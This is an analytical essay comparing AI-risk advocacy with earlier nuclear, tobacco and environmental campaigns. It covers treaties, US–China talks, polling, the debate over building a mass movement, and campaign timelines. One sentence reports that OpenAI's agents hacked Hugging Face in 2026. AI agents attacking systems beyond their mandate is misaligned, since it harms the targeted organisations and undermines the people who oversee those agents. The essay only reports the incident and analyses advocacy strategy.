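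Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, reached a more favorable result. They counted smokers instead of cigarettes in 170 countries, excluding China, and compared the ten years after each country ratified with the earlier trend for its income group. They estimated that ratification was associated with about 24 million fewer smokers under 25, the age group most likely to start, and 2 million more people who had quit between the ages of 45 and 59.

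Both studies could be right. Older adults smoke most of the world's cigarettes, so a drop in the number of teenagers who start smoking takes decades to show in total sales. Governments also tend to ratify when they already want to act, so some of the decline that Paraje and colleagues found might have happened without a treaty.

Studies of the measures themselves give clearer results. According to *Tobacco control policies in the 21st century*, daily smoking in countries that started early fell by 0.39 to 0.50 percentage points for each extra point on an index of policy strength. Countries that started with weak policies and many smokers struggled to reduce smoking even as their scores rose. *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) found that the longer a country had belonged to the treaty, the more likely it was to have smoking bans and picture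 warnings.

A country can adopt tobacco controls without joining the treaty. The United States never ratified it, yet adult smoking there fell from about 22 percent in 2003 to about 11 percent twenty years later. The treaty probably helps most where a health ministry is weak and needs an outside reason to act. In *Impact of the WHO FCTC on tobacco control*, Kenya, Brazil and Pakistan reported that taking part in the negotiations had brought ministries together and drawn in campaign groups, and that strong policies followed.

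### A treaty for a few states

Some of the countries whose economies had the most to lose from tobacco control stayed out of the treaty. Indonesia, which has a large cigarette industry, never joined. *Influence of the WHO framework convention on tobacco control on tobacco legislation* compares six African countries, of which only Malawi, whose economy depended largely on tobacco exports, had not joined. Other countries could go ahead without them because a smoking ban in Kenya, for example, protects Kenyans regardless of what Indonesia does.

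A treaty against catastrophic AI risks would need to include the countries with the most to lose from it. If 180 states ratified it and the United States and China did not, the companies closest to building superintelligence could continue. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty tried to solve this problem by naming 44 countries that must all ratify it before it takes effect. Nine of them, including the United States and China, have not, so the treaty is not in force. An AI treaty would need to name fewer countries, perhaps the two leading ones and the handful that supply advanced chips and the machines to make them, but any one of them could block it.

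The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention exempts national security and leaves governments much choice in how to apply it to private companies. It might grow stricter over time, as the tobacco treaty did, but that treaty's smuggling protocol took effect 23 years after WHO's members first called for a convention, about twice as long as American campaigners waited for FDA regulation.

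The United States and China have not agreed to a convention on AI so far. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while the Chinese call it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes it as one part of an eight-point agreement that also covered tariffs, so a trade dispute could interrupt it.

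Both governments expected the next round in November. On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the work had begun and that he expected methods for testing models before release to be shared later. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

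The alliance's methods don't suit talks like these. Neither government needs help following the discussion, and no third delegation is present to see who gets the Dirty Ashtray award. American campaigners could do more by lobbying at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, each country would need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The safety bill now before Congress would do this in the United States. Campaigners can't lobby that way in Beijing, where independent pressure groups have little room to operate. Scientists who know their Chinese counterparts, as the Pugwash physicists knew the Soviets, have a better chance of reaching officials there.

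## How AI differs from bombs, reactors and cigarettes

The tobacco treaty could work without Indonesia, but an AI treaty would need both the United States and China. AI also differs from the older causes in ways that matter within a single country. Six conditions helped the earlier coalitions, and AI risk campaigners have only some of them.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | Tobacco | Environment | AI |
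|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Yes: survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Few before Chernobyl | Yes: smokers, then nonsmokers | Yes: people living with smog and dirty rivers | Yes for present harms, no for loss of control |
| Simple demand that stays valid | Yes: a mutual freeze | Yes: no reactor here | Yes, until e-cigarettes | Yes for clean air, less so for climate | Only if very broad |
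| Identifiable opponent | Partly: two governments | Yes: the utility and the state | Yes: a few companies | Partly: factories, but also drivers | Yes, though some companies ask for regulation |
| Independent experts | Yes | A few dissident engineers | Yes | Yes | Some, but many work for the companies |
| Time to organize | Years | Years for each plant | Decades | Decades | Unknown, perhaps only a few years |
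| Costs that fall on few people | Mostly: arms makers and their workers | At first: utilities | Mostly: companies and smokers | Yes for factory rules, no for carbon prices | Yes for testing, no for a pause |

### Victims, demands and opponents

AI already has visible victims. Transformer mentions women humiliated by deepfakes, graduates struggling to find work, and moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because facial recognition software had wrongly identified him. His case led to a 2024 settlement that limits how Detroit's police use such software. Waging Nonviolence (2025) also credits the case with pushing cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology, but San Francisco had stopped its own agencies from using it eight months before the arrest.

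No AI that escaped human control is known to have killed anyone. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the victim was a company. The nuclear freeze campaigners also warned of something that had not happened, but they could show people photographs of Hiroshima. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent of Americans at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

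The demand "No reactor at Wyhl" meant the same thing in 1983 as in 1973, but a limit on the computation used to train a model can be out of date within a few years. Broader demands last longer. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Someone would still have to turn that demand into specific tests, and the coalition could split over them. A demand for a complete halt would not go out of date either, but only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. Data center moratoriums are also simple, but they limit buildings rather than models. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* counts at least 12 state legislatures that have considered them.

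AI campaigners can name their opponents more easily than climate campaigners could, because only a few companies build frontier AI, while billions of people burn fuel. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in those companies' leaders. But some of the companies support some regulation, which makes it harder to treat them as opponents. Felix De Simone of PauseAI's American branch, a former environmental organizer, told Transformer that part of the AI safety community still sees certain companies as the "good guys", a mistake he thinks climate campaigners stopped making decades ago.

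Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans most trust independent experts, outside both government and industry, to regulate AI. Such experts exist, but those who know the newest models best usually work for AI companies. Experts are also less worried than the public. In a Pew study that *Artificial Debates* cites, 47 percent of AI experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11 percent of the public. Anti-smoking campaigns could send people to their doctors for confirmation because doctors were usually more alarmed about smoking than their patients were, but an AI campaign can't rely on computer scientists to confirm its warnings.

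Testing rules would mainly cost the largest developers money, but a pause would cost many more people money. In The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, a member of the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people talk about public issues, notes that some experts think the United States would be in recession without spending on AI. If AI companies and their suppliers made up 40 percent of a retirement fund and a pause cut their value by a quarter, a worker with $50,000 in the fund would lose $5,000. Quinnipiac didn't mention such a loss when it asked about slower development, but opponents of a pause certainly would.

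### Support and priority

General polls show wide agreement on AI across parties. Navigator Research found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points since December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. Among those who wanted more were 74 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of independents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from the same month in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Two thirds disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

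It is less clear how much people care. Navigator Research found that they wanted the president and Congress to give AI more attention, but ranked it behind inflation and the economy. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* describes a Chapman University survey of 1,221 adults in April 2026, in which AI's possible harm to politics ranked third among Americans' fears, at 51.9 percent, and its possible harm to the economy ranked seventh. The survey had not included specific questions about AI before, so the ranking doesn't show that the fear is growing. The rise in Navigator's figure over ten months is better evidence of change.

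### Estimates of what protest achieved

Mustafa Suleyman argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that technologies as widely useful as AI always spread in the end. In *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Harrison answered that electricity and the printing press are poor comparisons for AI, because individual tinkerers developed them without corporate money or an arms race behind them. He instead examined how much difference protests had made against technologies with powerful backers.

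Harrison read about each case for two to five hours, then estimated how likely the outcome was with the protests and subtracted how likely it would have been without them. If Reagan had an 80 percent chance of softening his nuclear policy with the freeze campaign and a 50 percent chance without it, the campaign's effect would be 30 points. This differs from 30 percent of the credit, because a campaign can add only a few points to an outcome that was nearly certain without it.

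He put the freeze campaign's effect on Reagan's position at 20 to 40 percentage points, but on the later treaties at only 5 to 15. He estimated that protests added 10 to 30 points to the chance of Germany's nuclear phase-out, and 30 to 50 to the chance of Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. For CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, he estimated that campaigners added 5 to 25 points to the chance of the first national bans and 1 to 10 to the chance of stricter international rules. His highest range, 40 to 70, was for specific British climate policies after Extinction Rebellion's protests of 2019. The lower figures for international agreements make sense, because protesters in one country have little influence over other governments.

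Harrison says he may have missed important history and that he has taken part in AI protests himself. A bigger problem is that he chose cases in which governments or scientists restrained the technology. His list omits France, which kept building reactors despite large protests, so AI campaigners can't use his estimates to judge how often protest works. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI activism* objected that policymakers see AI as something like the railroads, far too valuable to treat like CFCs. Harrison had partly conceded this, noting that DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs while AI companies have no substitute for their best models.

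Two of Harrison's cases are still useful to campaigners who have no disaster to point to. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to test a balloon in Sweden for research on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The flight would have released no particles, but the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, and several environmental groups called for it to be cancelled, and Harvard's advisers suspended it about a month later. Harrison thinks protest works best when a technology is at such an early stage, especially if universities are developing it, and that the best time to protest against AI may therefore have been the 2010s. In the second case, opponents of genetically modified crops won in Europe although they could not prove the crops caused harm. Mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep were unrelated to the crops but made people suspicious of what companies and scientists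 were doing to food.

### Advice from environmentalists

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the history of environmentalism's partisan split for AI Impacts, compares AI safety today to environmentalism in the 1960s, when much of the public was undecided. He wants campaigners to make friends in both parties and to keep working with a party after it starts to pull away. As late as 1995, he notes, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubts about climate science, so environmentalists might still have won over others. He also recommends local issues, because national party leaders haven't yet told voters what to think about them. The data center protests fit this advice well, since they have drawn in conservative rural areas.

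Heninger's warning about "mission creep" is harder to put into practice. He wants a campaign to have many kinds of allies but few official positions, so it should welcome union members without adopting every union position. The AFL-CIO attached its own demands when it signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which suggests that large partners expect something in return.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, describes five mistakes of the climate movement. The target of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees came to look like a point past which all was lost, so when 2024 passed it, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. They treated preparing for warmer weather as surrender, and Al Gore called it a kind of laziness in 1992. They dismissed China as an obstacle, but it now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels. They relied on facts and fear,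 though people responded better to effects on their own lives. They also expected a big enough crisis to force action, but neither Hurricane Sandy nor Pakistan's 2022 floods did.

The advice about fear has the most support. In an Anthropic survey that the essay cites, 64 percent of respondents worried about job losses and 27 percent about AI going rogue, the lowest share for any concern. The FrameWorks Institute has found that people imagine AI's future as either progress or apocalypse and see both as unavoidable, which gives them little reason to ask for a law.

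The advice about cliffs and China may not transfer to AI. If AI systems that do AI research speed up progress as sharply as Chan and colleagues think possible, there may really be a point after which it is too late to act. China had commercial reasons to build solar panels, but a limit on AI would give it nothing to sell. The campaigner also points out that climate scientists had time to build a consensus, and that nobody promised fossil fuels would cure cancer.

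### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the public already supports AI regulation and that organizing a movement would put this advantage at risk. His first reason is that a movement can't easily change its demands. People join for a specific goal, and many feel betrayed when leaders change it, but useful AI policy keeps changing as companies find new ways to improve models. A movement formed around stopping at the level of GPT-4 would now have an unworkable demand, and rules on transparency or whistleblowers are too modest to excite a crowd.

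His example of a movement with a lasting goal is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, whose supporters had many different motives. He thinks it couldn't have moved on to another issue, and cites the UK Independence Party's weak results after the referendum. Later events weaken that example, since the party's former leader, Nigel Farage, led a new party, Reform UK, to the top of national polls in 2025, largely over immigration.

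Leicht's point about measuring success is stronger. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but there is no similar way to measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories could also make things worse. If protests stopped a company from releasing a model, the company might keep using it privately, and outsiders would know less about it.

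Leicht expects that, without a clear measure or a lasting demand, the movement's other causes will take over. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, the environment or large corporations, and politicians can satisfy them with laws that do nothing about catastrophe. He also fears a backlash. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to drop a ban on enforcing state AI laws, partly because they believed that opposition to it was spontaneous. A senator may take 5,000 protesters as a sign of what many more people think, even though he doesn't need their votes. If he learns that AI safety donors organized the protesters, he may dismiss them, along with people who would have protested anyway. The movement's worst moments would then hurt the experts too. Leicht prefers separate groups with narrow concerns, such as Encode, which combined youth advocacy with laws against sexual images of children.

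In spring 2026, after Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data center moratorium, Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* also argued that an alliance of the left and the populist right lacks the moderates who decide whether bills pass. If the alliance did succeed, it would pass a halt in the United States, which is the easy part, and postpone the treaty that makes a halt worthwhile. Money, chips and engineers would then move to countries with less democratic control. Leicht doubts that the moratorium could help moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, because senators such as Mark Warner rejected the whole idea. Leicht would start with transparency and incident reports, create a market for independent audits, and then fix the problems auditors find.

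### Replies from advocates of a broad base

Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins with organized groups that have power of their own. Michaël Trazzi's March protest in San Francisco, which Transformer describes as mostly male and nearly all white, illustrates McCoy's point. The article cites a 2025 survey that found women are more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to explain AI risk, thinks the field could explain itself to most people if it tried. A climate campaigner similarly argues that climate advocates had crises, in the form of severe storms, and policy ideas from researchers, but for a long time lacked a movement strong enough to use either.

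*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a post on the forum LessWrong that supports a pause, replies that a movement against AI is forming anyway, so people worried about extinction should try to steer it. It argues that Leicht's fear would come true only if safety advocates were strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its terms, which it considers unlikely. Leicht answered that this is quite likely, because making an idea popular takes much less power than writing an international agreement into law. He is more convincing on this point, because the nuclear freeze campaign made its demand popular and the House still weakened it.

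Two incidents support Leicht's worry about association. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the campaigner John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. The man police arrested over the April 2026 firebombing of Sam Altman's home had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack at once, as did other AI safety figures, but *AI populism's warning shots* notes that many Instagram users reacted differently. Support for regulation in Navigator's polls was higher that October than the previous December. The attack may have lost safety groups some allies in Washington, but there is no sign that it turned the public against regulation.

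### Disagreements about facts

Leicht and his critics disagree about what voters will care about. The LessWrong writer cites Blue Rose polling that shows AI becoming important to voters faster than any other issue, and expects concern about extinction to spread with it. Leicht expects politicians to take up the more popular complaint about jobs and leave out the rest. Quinnipiac's 73 percent figure supports the LessWrong writer's view, while Anthropic's 27 percent figure supports Leicht's. Asking the same people about both worries, and which one would change their vote, would help more than either figure.

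They also disagree about whether safety advocates can shape a bill. Sanders's moratorium bill would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections and mentions existential risks, so somebody got safety concerns into the draft. Leicht replies that the ban wouldn't reach chips already abroad or stop other countries from building up their own supply. The bill hasn't reached negotiations, so we don't know whether the export ban would survive them.

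The LessWrong writer predicts that national security officials would oppose a halt that bound only the United States, and that the president would veto it or seek an international one instead. Leicht thinks nobody should rely on that.

These disputes stem from a disagreement about how dangerous the present course is. Leicht thinks AI is developing under fortunate conditions, since scarce chips slow it down, several private companies compete, and democracies control most of the supply chain. The LessWrong writer thinks competition makes the companies hurry and that nobody yet knows how to control advanced systems. The writer also asks what Leicht would do if his auditors found a model too dangerous to continue, a fair question that his three steps don't answer.

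### How long movements take

The older campaigns took very different amounts of time.

| Campaign | Start | Peak | Law or treaty | Start to peak | Peak to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | April 1980 | June 1982 | Treaty on medium-range missiles, December 1987 | 2 years | 5.5 years |
| Nuclear power on the Rhine and in West Germany | 1970 | 1979 | Phase-out law, 2002 | 9 years | 23 years |
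| Nonsmokers' rights and tobacco control | 1971 | No clear peak | Federal tobacco law, 2009 | Not applicable | 38 years from the start |
| Earth Day | 1969 | April 1970 | Clean Air Act, December 1970 | Under 1 year | 8 months |
| AI risk advocacy | March 2023 | Not yet known | California's SB 53, 2025; no national US law | At least 3.5 years | Not yet known |

Smaller victories often came sooner. Arizona restricted smoking in public places two years after Clara Gouin founded her group, and about the same time passed between the 2023 pause letter and SB 53. Earth Day looks fast partly because conservation groups had existed for decades and Congress already had an air pollution law to renew. The table also leaves out campaigns that spent decades and got nothing.

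Forecasts of advanced AI vary as widely. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system around October 2032. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that spring, the experts' median forecast was 2050, assuming it arrives this century and using a more demanding definition. A treaty came seven years and eight months after the freeze campaign was founded. At that pace, AI campaigners would have a treaty in November 2030 counting from the pause letter, or in April 2034, after the Metaculus date, counting from the founding of Irreplaceable in August 2026. At the German pace, counting from 2023, a law would arrive in 2055, after both forecast dates.

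A disaster can shorten the last stage of a campaign. Less than four months after the Fukushima accident, the Bundestag voted to close every German reactor. But opponents of nuclear power had been organizing for four decades and had a party in parliament. This supports the advice in *The current AI strategic landscape* to build networks of activists, lobbyists and researchers before an opportunity comes.

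A short timetable also worsens one of the problems Leicht describes. Tobacco campaigners had years between the first separate smoking sections and Koop's finding that these weren't enough, so their members had time to learn why the demand had to change. AI campaigners may have to change their demands several times before most of their members can learn why.
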